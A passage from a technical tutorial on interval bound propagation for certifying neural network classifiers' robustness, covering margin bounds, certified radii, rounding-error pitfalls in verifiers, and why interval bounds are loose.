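In this example, merging the last layer with the logit subtraction gives tighter margin bounds for both targets than subtracting perfect logit intervals, even though the hidden intervals are rough. This does not hold for every network. Exact upper bounds on the logit differences, however, are always enough to decide whether a continuous classifier is robust. According to a lemma in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, such a classifier predicts the right class throughout the ball if and only if the exact upper bound on every target logit minus the true logit is negative.

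### All target classes in one calculation

A ten-class classifier has nine margins to bound, and each may reach its maximum at a different corner of the hidden box. There is no need for nine separate calculations, though. Stack the vectors $c'$ for all targets as the rows of a matrix $D$, and the constants $d'$ in a vector $d$. Each row of $D$ is a row of $W$ minus the true class's row. The following pseudocode adapts the code in *From adversarial examples to training robust models*:

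```
margin_bounds(W, b, l, u, y):
    D = W - W[y]        # subtract the true class's row from every row
    d = b - b[y]
    return max(D, 0) @ u + min(D, 0) @ l + d
```

Here `@` is matrix multiplication, and `max` and `min` compare each entry with zero. For the example network,

$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -2 \\ -2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad d = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \\ 0.1 \end{pmatrix},$$

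and the function returns 0, −0.4 and 0.1 for A, B and C.

The calculation multiplies $u$ by one matrix and $l$ by another. The version with centres and half-widths also takes two products, $D\mu$ and $|D|r$, so it is no faster at this step. It saved work in the hidden layers because they require both limits of each interval, but only the upper limit matters here. The tutorial's propagation function computes intervals for the outputs of every layer, including the logits, but the margin calculation uses only the intervals of the last hidden layer.

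The tutorial's code uses the opposite sign, as Wong and Kolter do, so it takes $l$ where a weight is positive and $u$ where it is negative. This gives lower bounds, which must be above zero for every wrong class. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) also uses this sign.

The entry for the true class compares the class with itself, so it is always exactly zero. The tutorial's code includes this entry and counts an image as an error if any of the ten lower limits is below zero. An image whose margin bound for some wrong class is exactly zero would therefore pass. To require a strict inequality, we leave out the true class and check that all the other margin bounds are negative. Neither version needs a separate check for misclassified images. If some wrong class has a higher logit than the true class at $x_0$, its margin there is positive,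 so any sound upper bound on that margin is positive too.

$D$ depends on the true class, so images with different labels need different matrices. The tutorial's code therefore sorts each batch by label and processes one digit at a time. Its last hidden layer has 100 units, so the matrices for all ten digits contain only 10 × 10 × 100 = 10,000 entries. For 1,000 classes and 512 hidden units, the total would be about 512 million. $D\mu + d$ can be computed without these matrices, by subtracting the true logit at $\mu$ from all the logits at $\mu$. But $|D|r$ can't be computed this way, because the absolute value applies after the subtraction. To reduce the computation that many classes require, Xu and colleagues introduced a technique called loss fusion in 2020 for a related training method that combines intervals with tighter linear bounds. As Kaulen and colleagues describe it, loss fusion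 computes the training loss directly, without the logit differences.

### How much merging helps in training

Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018) trained networks on bounds of this kind before Gowal and colleagues did. In *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, they trained large certifiably robust networks using several types of bound that trade precision against speed. Gowal and colleagues list merging as one difference from this work. Another is that they train by applying cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, to all the bounds together, whereas Mirman and colleagues apply softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, to the bound for each target.

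Gowal and colleagues measured the two changes separately by training three sizes of network on MNIST with each loss, with and without merging. They ran each combination ten times and chose a large radius, $\epsilon = 0.4$, to stress the method. The table gives the median certified error, computed with interval bounds alone.

| Network | Softplus, separate logits | Softplus, merged | Cross-entropy, separate logits | Cross-entropy, merged |
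|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30.09% | 26.21% | 25.67% | 24.94% |
| Medium | 20.24% | 19.96% | 18.10% | 18.02% |
| Large | 18.32% | 18.03% | 16.39% | 16.33% |

Merging lowered the median in all six comparisons, but the only large gain was 3.88 percentage points, for the small network with softplus. The middle half of the runs in that setting ranged from 28.6% to 32.0% without merging and from 25.0% to 28.5% with it, so the ranges do not overlap. With cross-entropy, the gain was only 0.73 points for the small network and less than 0.1 for the other two, well within the variation between runs. Switching from softplus to cross-entropy helped more than merging did at every network size.

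These figures understate the value of merging for checking a finished network, because Gowal and colleagues used merged bounds to evaluate every network in the table, including those they had trained on separate logits. The experiment therefore measures only the effect of merging during training. Measuring how much merging tightens the bound would require evaluating the same network with and without it. The columns with softplus and separate logits also don't reproduce the earlier method, because all the runs used Gowal and colleagues' own schedule, which raises the radius gradually during training.

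They add that merging tends to make results more consistent from run to run, but their numbers only partly support this. The interquartile range across runs narrowed clearly in three of the six comparisons: from 0.89 to 0.27 points for the medium network with softplus, from 0.78 to 0.50 for the same network with cross-entropy, and from 1.38 to 0.74 for the large network with cross-entropy. It hardly changed in two others, and it widened from 2.67 to 3.53 for the small network with cross-entropy.

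Merging adds little computation when there are ten classes, and later papers often include it in the method's definition. Both *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) and *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) treat the logit differences as the outputs of the network's last layer and apply the interval rules to that network.

Gowal and colleagues attribute the smaller gains in larger networks to their greater capacity, which lets them adapt to make their bounds tight. The gap formula suggests how this might happen. A network trained on separate logits can reduce its loss by giving competing classes weights of opposite signs, or by narrowing the intervals of the hidden units that those classes share. Either change shrinks the gap, leaving less for merging to remove. Gowal and colleagues did not compare the last-layer weights of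 the two groups, so this explanation is a conjecture.

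## When does the bound prove that no attack works, and what does the proof leave open?

An input has a certificate if its margin bound is below zero for every wrong class. The proof takes one line. For every allowed input $x$ and every wrong class $t$,

$$z_t(x) - z_y(x) = m_t(x) \le m_t^* \le \overline{m}_t < 0,$$

so the true class has the highest logit at $x$, and the network predicts it. The argument does not depend on how an attacker looks for $x$. It therefore covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, and attackers who know all the weights.

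On the worked network at $\epsilon = 0.1$, the bound of −0.4 for B rules out any attack that changes the prediction to B, but the bound of 0.1 for C does not rule out an attack that changes it to C, so the input has no certificate. A bound of zero or more does not prove that an attack exists. In this example, the true worst-case margin for C is −0.3, so no attack to C works. When the bounds give no certificate and PGD finds no attack, the input is undecided, though a slower, tighter method may still settle it.

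### The largest certified radius

A smaller radius may still give a certificate. At radius $\epsilon$, both hidden units of the worked network have half-width $2\epsilon$, so the merged bounds are

$$\overline{m}_B = -0.8 + 4\epsilon, \qquad \overline{m}_C = -0.7 + 8\epsilon.$$

The bound for C reaches zero first, at $\epsilon = 0.0875$, so the input is certified at every smaller radius. Bounding the logits separately gives $-0.8 + 12\epsilon$ and $-0.7 + 12\epsilon$, and the certified radius is about 0.058. Merging the last layer makes the certified radius 50% larger, but it is still half the true radius of 0.175.

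These formulas hold up to $\epsilon = 0.2$, where the lower limit of $h_2$ reaches zero. In a large network, the bounds change slope whenever a limit of some hidden unit crosses zero, so no single formula covers all radii. Bisection doesn't need a formula. It only requires that the margin bounds never fall as $\epsilon$ grows, so that if a radius passes the test, every smaller radius does too. The bounds never fall because a larger input box contains the smaller one, and each propagation rule preserves this containment.

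```
certified_radius(x, y, high, steps):
    low = 0
    repeat steps times:
        mid = (low + high) / 2
        if every margin bound at radius mid is below zero:
            low = mid
        else:
            high = mid
    return low
```

The search assumes that the network classifies $x$ correctly and that the test fails at `high`. Starting with `high` at 0.1 on the worked network, it tries 0.05, where the bound for C is −0.3, and then 0.075, where it is −0.1. Both pass. At 0.0875 the bound is exactly zero, so the test fails, and 0.08125 passes. After ten steps, `low` and `high` are less than 0.0001 apart. The search returns `low` so that the reported radius is one that passed the test. Each step takes one interval pass.

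Wong and Kolter use Newton's method with their tighter bound because they find that the problem is convex in $\epsilon$, and it takes five or six steps. Interval bounds need not be convex. In the example, the bound for B rises to zero at $\epsilon = 0.2$ and stays there. For correctly classified images, Wong and Kolter found certified radii of around 0.007 on an ordinary digit classifier and around 0.1 on one trained for robustness at that radius.

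### Certified accuracy over a test set

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate at a chosen radius. Certified error is the remaining share, made up of inputs that are misclassified or have no certificate. PGD error is the share of inputs that the network misclassifies after a PGD attack.

The true worst-case error is the share of inputs for which some allowed perturbation, possibly none at all, produces a wrong answer. Every input that PGD turns into an error belongs to this group, and no input with a certificate does. Therefore

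$$\text{PGD error} \le \text{worst-case error} \le \text{certified error},$$

provided that all three use the same test set and perturbation set.

The tutorial *From adversarial examples to training robust models* reports a lower and an upper bound on the worst-case error of a digit classifier trained on interval bounds. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the PGD error is 7.79% and the certified error is 9.67%. Of the 10,000 test images, 779 have a known attack or are misclassified from the start, 9,033 are certified, and 188 are undecided. The tutorial's network trained on PGD attacks has a PGD error of 2.86% and a certified error of 100%. The interval bound certifies no images for this network, so its true error could be anywhere from 2.86% to 100%, and the high certified error is not evidence that the network is easy to attack.

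Lower and upper limits on worst-case error are more informative together than alone when they are close. On a set of human activity recordings, Wong and Kolter's bound put the worst-case error of one network between 21.52% and 21.90%. The network is quite vulnerable, and neither a better attack nor a better verifier would change that conclusion.

A certificate covers only one input. Certified accuracy estimates how often new inputs from the same source as the test set will have certificates, but it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular new input. For the tutorial's interval-trained network, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.3 percentage points.

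### Certificates without the true label

A deployed classifier has no labels to work with, but we can still compute the margin bounds by using the predicted class in place of the true class. If the bounds are all negative, the prediction is the same throughout the ball around the input, but that prediction may be wrong. For example, if the input to the network in the worked example belonged to C, the calculation would be the same, and the wrong answer A would still be certified at every radius below 0.0875.

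Wong and Kolter use such certificates to detect attacks. Suppose someone changes each pixel of a correctly classified image $x^*$ by at most $\epsilon$ and submits the result $x$. Then $x^*$ lies in the ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $x$. If $x$ has a certificate at this radius, the network gives both images the same, correct class, so the attack has failed. A system that flags every input without a certificate therefore catches every successful attack of this size.

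On the tutorial's interval-trained network, this system would raise false alarms on between 4.52% and 9.67% of the unmodified test images, depending on how many of the misclassified images have a certificate for their wrong class. An attacker can also trigger alarms by moving an image towards a decision boundary without crossing it. The attacker cannot do this to an image with a certificate at radius $2\epsilon$, because the ball of radius $2\epsilon$ contains the ball of radius $\epsilon$ around every version the attacker can submit.

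### Perturbations outside the set

The proof covers only the set of perturbations that we put into the calculation. The notebook *Certification of Robustness using Intervals* includes an unusually narrow set, in which pixels brighter than 0.995 may rise to 1 and all others stay fixed. A certificate for this set gives no protection against an attacker who darkens a pixel. The standard $\ell_\infty$ ball is much broader, but it excludes any image in which even one pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$. It also excludes most slight rotations, since they can change many pixels by large amounts. Wong and Kolter cite specially made glasses that fooled face recognition software, and no small $\ell_\infty$ ball would contain the change they make to an image.

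*Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) shows that what a certificate covers also depends on how we measure distance. An $\ell_\infty$ certificate of radius $\epsilon$ covers every Euclidean perturbation of length up to $\epsilon$, because no coordinate can change by more than the total length. It does not cover a slightly longer perturbation that changes only one pixel. Conversely, for images with 784 pixels, a Euclidean certificate of radius $r$ covers all $\ell_\infty$ perturbations only up to $r/28$, because changing every pixel by $r/28$ gives a Euclidean length of $r$.

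### Rounding errors

The proof treats the network as a function on real numbers, but computers usually work in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. Murray (2026) points out in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that rounding matters both when the deployed network runs and when the certifier computes its result.

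A change to the worked network shows how rounding can break a proof. The change adds 4,194,304 to the bias of $h_1$ and subtracts twice that number from the biases of A and B, which both have weight 2 on $h_1$. In exact arithmetic, the changed network has the same logits as the original throughout the ball. At $\epsilon = 0.08$, the margin bounds are still −0.48 for B and −0.06 for C, so the input has a certificate.

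But single-precision numbers of this size are 0.5 apart. If the computer starts each sum with the bias, it stores $h_1$ as 4,194,304.5 at both the original input (0.6, 0.2) and the allowed perturbed input (0.6, 0.12). After the subtraction, $h_1$ adds 1.0 to A's logit in both cases, instead of 1.6 and 1.44. The original input gives 1.4 for A and 1.3 for C, so the prediction is still right. The perturbed input gives 1.48 for A and 1.54 for C, so the network predicts C despite the certificate.

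Murray did something similar to real networks to test a formally verified certifier by Tobler and colleagues. The certifier computes in exact arithmetic and uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the margin can change with Euclidean distance. Murray added a million to the bias of every unit in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and cancelled it in the output layer. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, he found an allowed image that the network classified differently. The method would probably also work against interval bounds computed in exact arithmetic, because a bias moves an interval without widening it.

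In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) hid a backdoor from MIPVerify, the exact verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. The backdoor consists of a few units added to a digit classifier so that raising the top left pixel above 0.05 shifts every prediction to the next digit. It depends on a sum of the form $\omega + 1 - \omega$. This equals 1, but for a large enough $\omega$ the computer gets 0 if it adds the 1 before subtracting $\omega$. The network and the verifier added the terms in different orders, so the verifier missed the backdoor. At a radius of 0.1, it reported an error of 4.38%, the same as for the original network. The correct figure was 100%, since an attacker could always trigger the backdoor.

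The proposed defence changes each weight at random by up to one part in a billion, which does not affect normal predictions. The two large weights then no longer cancel, which permanently disables the backdoor in about half the cases. In a case where the backdoor still worked, MIPVerify detected it for 98.3% of the test images.

An attacker can sometimes exploit rounding error without controlling the weights. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) attacked fixed networks that they had trained for robustness in the usual way. They dimmed each image until MIPVerify could only just verify it as safe, and obtained the perturbation that came closest to changing the prediction. They then made tiny random changes to that perturbation, hoping that rounding would change the prediction. They tried 64 images on five implementations of the same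 calculations and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. The success rate depended heavily on the implementation. It was 32 of 64 for Winograd, a fast convolution algorithm, and 8 of 64 for matrix multiplication on the same graphics processor.

Loose bounds happen to give some protection against rounding errors. In Jia and Rinard's experiment, CROWN, an incomplete verifier based on linear bounds, certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the dimmed ones. Jia and Rinard could fool CROWN only by designing the network and its weights themselves. On normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii between about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$. A search among ordinary 8-bit images at the usual radii found none. None of these experiments used plain interval bounds, but they suggest that rounding is a small problem for honestly trained networks and a serious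 one for networks from an untrusted supplier.

The standard remedy is outward rounding, in which the certifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up as it computes them. Each interval then contains both the exact result and the rounded result of the same operation. In the modified example at $\epsilon = 0.08$, the part of $h_1$ above 4,194,304 gets the interval [0.5, 1.5] instead of [0.64, 0.96]. The bound for C rises to at least 0.22, so the certifier no longer issues the false certificate.

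Outward rounding works only if the certifier follows the operations of the deployed network. Slides from the company Continental (2026) give an example in double precision, where numbers just above $2^{53}$ are 2 apart. Adding 1 and 1 and then adding $2^{53}$ gives exactly $2^{53} + 2$, so outward rounding leaves an interval of zero width. But a processor that adds the ones to $2^{53}$ one at a time gets $2^{53}$, which lies outside that interval. The slides announce a verifier, FPSoundIBP, whose algorithm is meant to allow for different orders of addition.

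Merging the last layer creates a similar mismatch, because the deployed network rounds each logit separately and never computes the merged weights. Jia and Rinard's attack on CROWN exploited this kind of merging in the hidden layers. A sound interval certifier must therefore also allow for rounding errors in the two logits it compares.

In Murray's tests, an existing verifier called GPUPoly lost most of its certificates on most of the networks once it allowed for single-precision rounding. His own method lost few, except on CIFAR-10. Jia and Rinard also suggest restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed step sizes, chosen large enough that rounding the result to the nearest allowed value removes all numerical error.

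### Do certificates make a classifier secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security, and that today's guarantees may provide "more security theater than actual security". Their main point is that wrong answers can have certificates too. Academic tests use the true labels, but a deployed system has only predictions, so its operators cannot tell from a certificate whether someone has already tampered with the input. In an extreme case, a classifier that always gives the same answer has a useless certificate for every input.

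In the worked network, the bound can also certify a wrong prediction on an attacked input. If the attacker lowers $x_2$ from 0.2 to 0, the network wrongly predicts C. The margin bound for A over C is then $-0.1 + 8\epsilon$, and B is further behind C, so the bound certifies C at every radius below 0.0125.

The best reply is in Wong and Kolter's detection result, published seven years earlier. To get that certificate, the attacker had to move $x_2$ by 0.2, sixteen times the certified radius. If a tampered input has a certificate at radius $\epsilon$, then either the change was larger than $\epsilon$, the network had already misclassified the original, or the attack failed. A certificate therefore gives information about tampering, as long as the defender fixes $\epsilon$ in advance instead of accepting whatever radius an input gets.

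Cullen and colleagues accept that predictions stay constant against attackers who respect the certified radius and norm, so the disagreement is mostly about whether real attackers stay within those limits. An attacker who needs a change to be invisible may have to keep it small, but one who wears patterned glasses or rotates an image doesn't have to. The guarantee doesn't cover attackers who exceed the limits, and Wong and Kolter list attacks beyond simple norm bounds as an open problem.

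The position paper also warns that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search, and recommends restricting certificates to trusted users. For interval bounds, this restriction helps less against an attacker who has the weights and can compute the same bounds. The concern is greater if a system reports certified radii to outsiders.

Cullen and colleagues consider the objection that even partial protection improves security. They agree, but expect that calling it a guarantee will lead operators to neglect other defences. They support this prediction by comparison with differential privacy, a method for protecting personal data, where they see a risk that formal guarantees become advertising. They offer no direct evidence about operators who use robustness certificates, and call for research on how the presentation of certificates affects users' expectations.

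## Why is the bound so loose on ordinary networks?

Interval bounds are loose mainly because they let each hidden unit vary independently within its interval, although the units share the same inputs. For example, $x - x$ is always zero, but if $x$ lies between 0 and 1, the interval rule gives [−1, 1]. It treats the two copies of $x$ as separate numbers, so the upper limit is 1 − 0 and the lower limit is 0 − 1. This is called the dependency problem.

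### One input used twice

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with a small steering network. Its inputs are the distance $x$ to another aircraft, between 4 and 6, and an angle $y$, between 1 and 5. The two hidden units compute $2x + 3y$ and $x + y$, and the output is the first minus the second. The hidden intervals are [11, 27] and [5, 11], so the output interval is [0, 22]. But the output simplifies to $x + 2y$, which stays between 6 and 16. Reaching 22 would require $x = 6$ and $y = 5$ in the first hidden unit and $x = 4$ and $y = 1$ in the second. Plain intervals therefore cannot prove the desired property, that the output never exceeds 20, even though it is true.

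The same thing happens to class C in the worked network, where the interval bound at $\epsilon = 0.1$ is 0.1 but the true worst-case margin is −0.3. The input $x_1$ cancels out of the true margin, but the bound combines $h_1 = 0.6$, which requires $x_1 = 0.5$, with $h_2 = 0.6$, which requires $x_1 = 0.7$. Both require $x_2 = 0.1$, so the whole error of 0.4 comes from letting $x_1$ take two values at once.

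The first layer turns the square of allowed inputs into a diamond with corners (0.6, 0.4), (0.8, 0.2), (1.0, 0.4) and (0.8, 0.6). The smallest box around this diamond has twice its area, and the margin for C is largest at a corner of the box that lies outside the diamond.

At radius $\epsilon$, the worst-case margin for C is $-0.7 + 4\epsilon$. The interval bound is $-0.7 + 8\epsilon$, which rises twice as fast, so the true safe radius is twice the certified one.

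The error in the bound for C is $4\epsilon$, so it shrinks with the input box. Wang and colleagues use this by cutting the input range into pieces and bounding each piece separately. In the worked network, one cut is enough. If $x_1$ lies between 0.5 and 0.6, the bound for C is −2(0.6) + 2(0.5) + 0.1 = −0.1. If it lies between 0.6 and 0.7, the bound is −2(0.7) + 2(0.6) + 0.1 = −0.1. Since B was already ruled out, this proves that the input is safe at $\epsilon = 0.1$. But cutting every pixel's interval in half for a 28-by-28 image would give $2^{784}$ pieces, so the method is better suited to networks with few inputs.

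### Two affine layers in a row

Merging the last layer avoids this loss for the final subtraction, but the same loss occurs between any two affine layers that we bound in turn. With matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ and no activation between them, the true half-widths are $|W_2 W_1|\,r$, while intervals give $|W_2||W_1|\,r$. For output $i$ and input $j$, the two matrices have the entries

$$\Big|\sum_k (W_2)_{ik}(W_1)_{kj}\Big| \;\le\; \sum_k \big|(W_2)_{ik}(W_1)_{kj}\big|.$$

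Each term in the sums is the effect of input $j$ on output $i$ along the path through hidden unit $k$. Paths with opposite signs cancel in the sum on the left, but their magnitudes add in the sum on the right. If every input can vary, the half-widths are equal exactly when, for each input and output, no two paths have opposite signs.

In the worked network, the paths from $x_1$ to the margin for C have weights −2 and 2, and the paths from $x_2$ have weights −2 and −2. The true half-width is (0 + 4) × 0.1 = 0.4, but the interval half-width is (4 + 4) × 0.1 = 0.8. For B, the weight on $h_1$ is zero, so each input affects the margin through only one path. Nothing cancels, so the interval bound for B is exact.

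Matrices with no negative entries always meet the condition, and some matrices with negative entries do too. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* shows how restrictive the condition is for networks with weights of both signs. If no weight is zero, four paths connect any two inputs to any two outputs through each hidden unit. These paths use four weights, each of which appears in two paths, so the product of all four path weights is a product of squares and therefore positive. If no paths cancel, each entry of $W_2 W_1$ has the same sign as its paths, so the signs of any three of the four entries for these inputs and outputs determine the sign of the fourth. For ten inputs and ten outputs, we can choose only 19 of the 100 signs freely. Ordinary training does not enforce this constraint.

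Random weights show how much cancellation to expect without it. If the weights are independent and normally distributed around zero, the sum of $n$ absolute path weights grows in proportion to $n$, while the signed sum grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. Let tightness be the true half-width divided by the interval half-width, so that a tightness of 1 means an exact bound. For two random layers with $n$ hidden units between them, the average true half-width divided by the average interval half-width is about

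$$\frac{\sqrt{2n/\pi}}{2n/\pi} = \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2n}}.$$

With 500 hidden units this is 0.056, so the intervals are about 18 times too wide after only two layers.

### What ReLUs change

The box loses no dependency at a ReLU that is always off, because the output is always zero. When a ReLU is always on, it copies its input, but the box doesn't record how that input was computed. If all the ReLUs are stable, we can still recover the exact range by removing the units that are off and multiplying the remaining matrices together, as we did for C.

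An unstable ReLU rules this out. Let $x$ lie between −1 and 1, and consider

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = |x|.$$

The true maximum is 1, but interval bounds give 2 because each ReLU can reach 1 on its own. Treating both units as on would give $x - x = 0$, which is below the true maximum and therefore unsound. No single matrix describes the network over the whole input range. Computing a tighter bound requires tracking how each unstable ReLU depends on the input, which is most of the work in more precise methods.

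The bound can be exact even when ReLUs are unstable. For $x$ in [−1, 1], $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$, and intervals give its exact range, [−1, 1], even though both ReLUs are unstable. Raising $x$ never lowers either term, so both are largest at $x = 1$. The same argument works for any network with one hidden layer and no opposing paths. Each output then moves in only one direction as a given input increases, so a single corner of the input box puts every relevant hidden unit at the limit that the bound uses.

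*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* also indicates how much unstable ReLUs matter in practice. Its local measure of tightness assumes a radius so small that no ReLU changes state. The paper compares this measure with the exact tightness, computed with a mixed-integer solver, for small convolutional networks trained on MNIST at $\epsilon = 0.05$. The average difference was below 0.5% for radii up to 0.05 and 2.2% at 0.1. Opposing paths through stable units therefore explain almost all of the looseness in these networks. The networks were all trained for robustness, with PGD or with interval bounds, so unstable ReLUs may matter more in ordinary networks.

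### How the intervals grow with depth

The first layer of the worked network has the matrix

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If we apply $H$ ten times without activations, each output is one of the inputs multiplied by 32, so the true half-widths grow by a factor of 32. Interval propagation doubles the half-widths at every layer, for a total factor of 1,024. The computed intervals are therefore 32 times too wide, even though each layer has only two units.

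For a wider network with ReLUs, we can estimate the growth just before training starts. A common choice, known as Kaiming or He initialisation, draws each weight from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $2/n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs to each unit. The average absolute weight is then $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sqrt{2/n} = 2/\sqrt{\pi n}$. The new half-width of a unit is the sum of $n$ incoming half-widths, each multiplied by an absolute weight, so an affine layer multiplies the average half-width by

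$$n \cdot \frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi n}} = 2\sqrt{\frac{n}{\pi}}.$$

The ReLU then removes half of the width on average. To see why, take two units with the same half-width $r$ and opposite centres $c$ and $-c$. After the ReLU, their widths add up to

$$[\mathrm{ReLU}(c + r) - \mathrm{ReLU}(c - r)] + [\mathrm{ReLU}(-c + r) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-c - r)] = 2r,$$

compared with $4r$ before it. With weights that are symmetric around zero, $c$ and $-c$ are equally likely, so the average width halves. This holds for small intervals, where about half the units are on and half are off, and for very wide ones, where nearly every unit counts as unstable.

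An affine layer and its ReLU therefore multiply the average half-width by $\sqrt{n/\pi}$. For $n = 100$ the factor is 5.6, and three such layers together multiply the half-width by about 180. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the average half-width in the third hidden layer is 18.

The calculation assumes that the weights are symmetric around zero and independent of each other and of the incoming half-widths. It also leaves out biases and batch normalisation. Training breaks the independence, so the result describes a newly initialised network and is only a rough guide to a trained one.

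Shi and colleagues derive the same factor and list its values for a seven-layer convolutional network, averaged over 100 random draws. For units with 27, 576, 1,152 and 32,768 inputs, they report 2.93, 13.54, 19.15 and 102.13, which match $\sqrt{n/\pi}$ to the last digit. They probably checked only the average absolute weight. The units with 27 inputs are in the first layer, which has no ReLU before it to halve the intervals, so measuring the actual interval growth would have given about 5.9 instead of 2.93. They support the halving with a proof.

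Multiplying these factors over that network's six hidden layers, without the halving before the first one, gives a growth factor of about 40 million. At $\epsilon = 8/255$, a common radius for CIFAR-10, the intervals entering the last hidden ReLUs would have an average half-width of more than a million. The initialisation, however, keeps the values themselves at roughly the same size from layer to layer.

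Some of the growth in interval width is real, because the first affine layer's intervals are exact. After that layer, the true ranges of a wide network stay about the same size if the radius is too small for any ReLU to change state. This is because each entry in the matrix that maps the input to a given layer is a sum over about $n/2$ active units, so each new layer multiplies the entries' variance by $(n/2)(2/n) = 1$. In the example with $n = 100$, the true half-widths grow by a factor of about 5.6 over three layers, while the intervals grow by a factor of 180 and end up about 32 times too wide.

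Smaller initial weights can stop the intervals from growing, but they shrink the true ranges by the same factor, so the tightness doesn't change. For random linear networks, *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* proves that tightness falls exponentially with depth, whatever the variance of the weights. Its measurements on random ReLU networks show the same pattern. *TorchLean* (2026), which formalises interval propagation in a proof assistant, attributes the looseness to correlations that intervals lose as linear layers repeatedly mix the coordinates.

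### A network that resists PGD but gets no certificates

*From adversarial examples to training robust models* tests interval bounds on a network that seems hard to attack. The network has four convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, and it classifies MNIST digits. After ordinary training it misclassifies 1.06% of the test images, but a 20-step PGD attack with $\epsilon = 0.1$ raises the error to 70.83%. A new copy trained on images perturbed by PGD has an error of 0.85% on the original test images and 2.83% under the same attack. Doubling the number of steps raises the PGD error only to 2.86%, and changing the step size or starting from random points gives 2.84%.

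Yet intervals certify none of this network's test images at $\epsilon = 0.1$, although it classifies 9,915 of them correctly. According to the tutorial, the bounds only begin to certify a useful share of images at radii below 0.001. At 0.0001, the certified error is 2.61%, so 176 correctly classified images still have no certificate. Neighbouring grey levels in an 8-bit image are 1/255, or about 0.004, apart, so a certificate at radius 0.0001 around such an image covers no other 8-bit image.

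Shi and colleagues give a growth factor of $\sqrt{n}/4$ per layer for the default initialisation in PyTorch, the library the tutorial uses. Across the five hidden layers of the tutorial's network, these factors multiply to about 1,100. Before training, a radius of 0.1 therefore gives an average half-width of about 110 in the last hidden layer, and a radius of 0.0001 gives about 0.1. Training changes the weights, but intervals over 100 wide would explain why no image gets a certificate.

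The looseness of the bound depends on how the weights compute the function, as well as on the function itself. In the worked network, we can make the bound for C as loose as we like without changing any predictions. For example, we can add two identical hidden units, $h_3 = h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$, and add $50h_3 - 50h_4$ to the logit of C. These terms cancel for every input, so the logits and the true safe radius stay the same, and PGD can do no more damage than before. But the interval bound for C at $\epsilon = 0.1$ rises from 0.1 to 10.1, because the box includes points where $h_3$ is high and $h_4$ is low.

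The tutorial also plots the loss around one test image and finds it much flatter after adversarial training, both along the gradient and in a random direction. This is further evidence that the training made the network more robust, but it covers only two directions out of 784. The experiment does show that training against attacks need not make interval bounds useful. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the perturbed images that PGD finds, but it does not directly discourage large weights on opposing paths.

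The bound is also loose on CIFAR-10. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* reports a local tightness of 0.001 for a four-layer convolutional network trained with PGD at $\epsilon = 2/255$ and 0.007 for one trained at $8/255$, so the intervals were roughly 1,000 and 140 times too wide. These networks are small by current standards. Larger ones usually have more layers and more units per layer, both of which make intervals looser at initialisation, though how much of this effect remains after training would have to be measured. In 2026, Melis and colleagues still describe adversarially trained networks as difficult to verify, even with much tighter bounds than intervals.

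## How much tighter are other bounds, and what do they cost?

Tighter bounds keep some of the dependencies between values that interval bounds discard. On ordinary networks, they can be several orders of magnitude tighter. The fastest keep a linear function for each hidden unit and need only a few times the computation of an interval pass. The slowest track whether each ReLU is on or off and can take hours on a single image.

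### The triangle around an unstable ReLU

Suppose the input $z$ of a ReLU lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, and let $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. Interval propagation records only that $0 \le h \le u$. It therefore allows every pair $(z, h)$ in a rectangle of width $u - l$ and height $u$. The smallest convex region that contains the true pairs is a triangle:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

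The two lower limits follow the ReLU. The upper limit is the straight line that joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the interval. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, credit this relaxation to Ehlers (2017).

For the input interval [−1, 1], the box has area 2 and the triangle has area 0.5. The triangle's bounds on $h$ also depend on $z$. At $z = -1$, the triangle allows only $h = 0$, while the box still allows $h = 1$.

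### Two lines for each ReLU

CROWN, published in 2018, and DeepPoly, published in 2019, replace the triangle with the region between two lines:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

For [−1, 1], this region has area 1 whatever the slope $\alpha$, so it is looser than the triangle. But with one line on each side, no solver is necessary. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) describe the calculation in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*. They compute a lower bound on the true logit minus the target logit. For an upper bound on the attack margin, the steps are:

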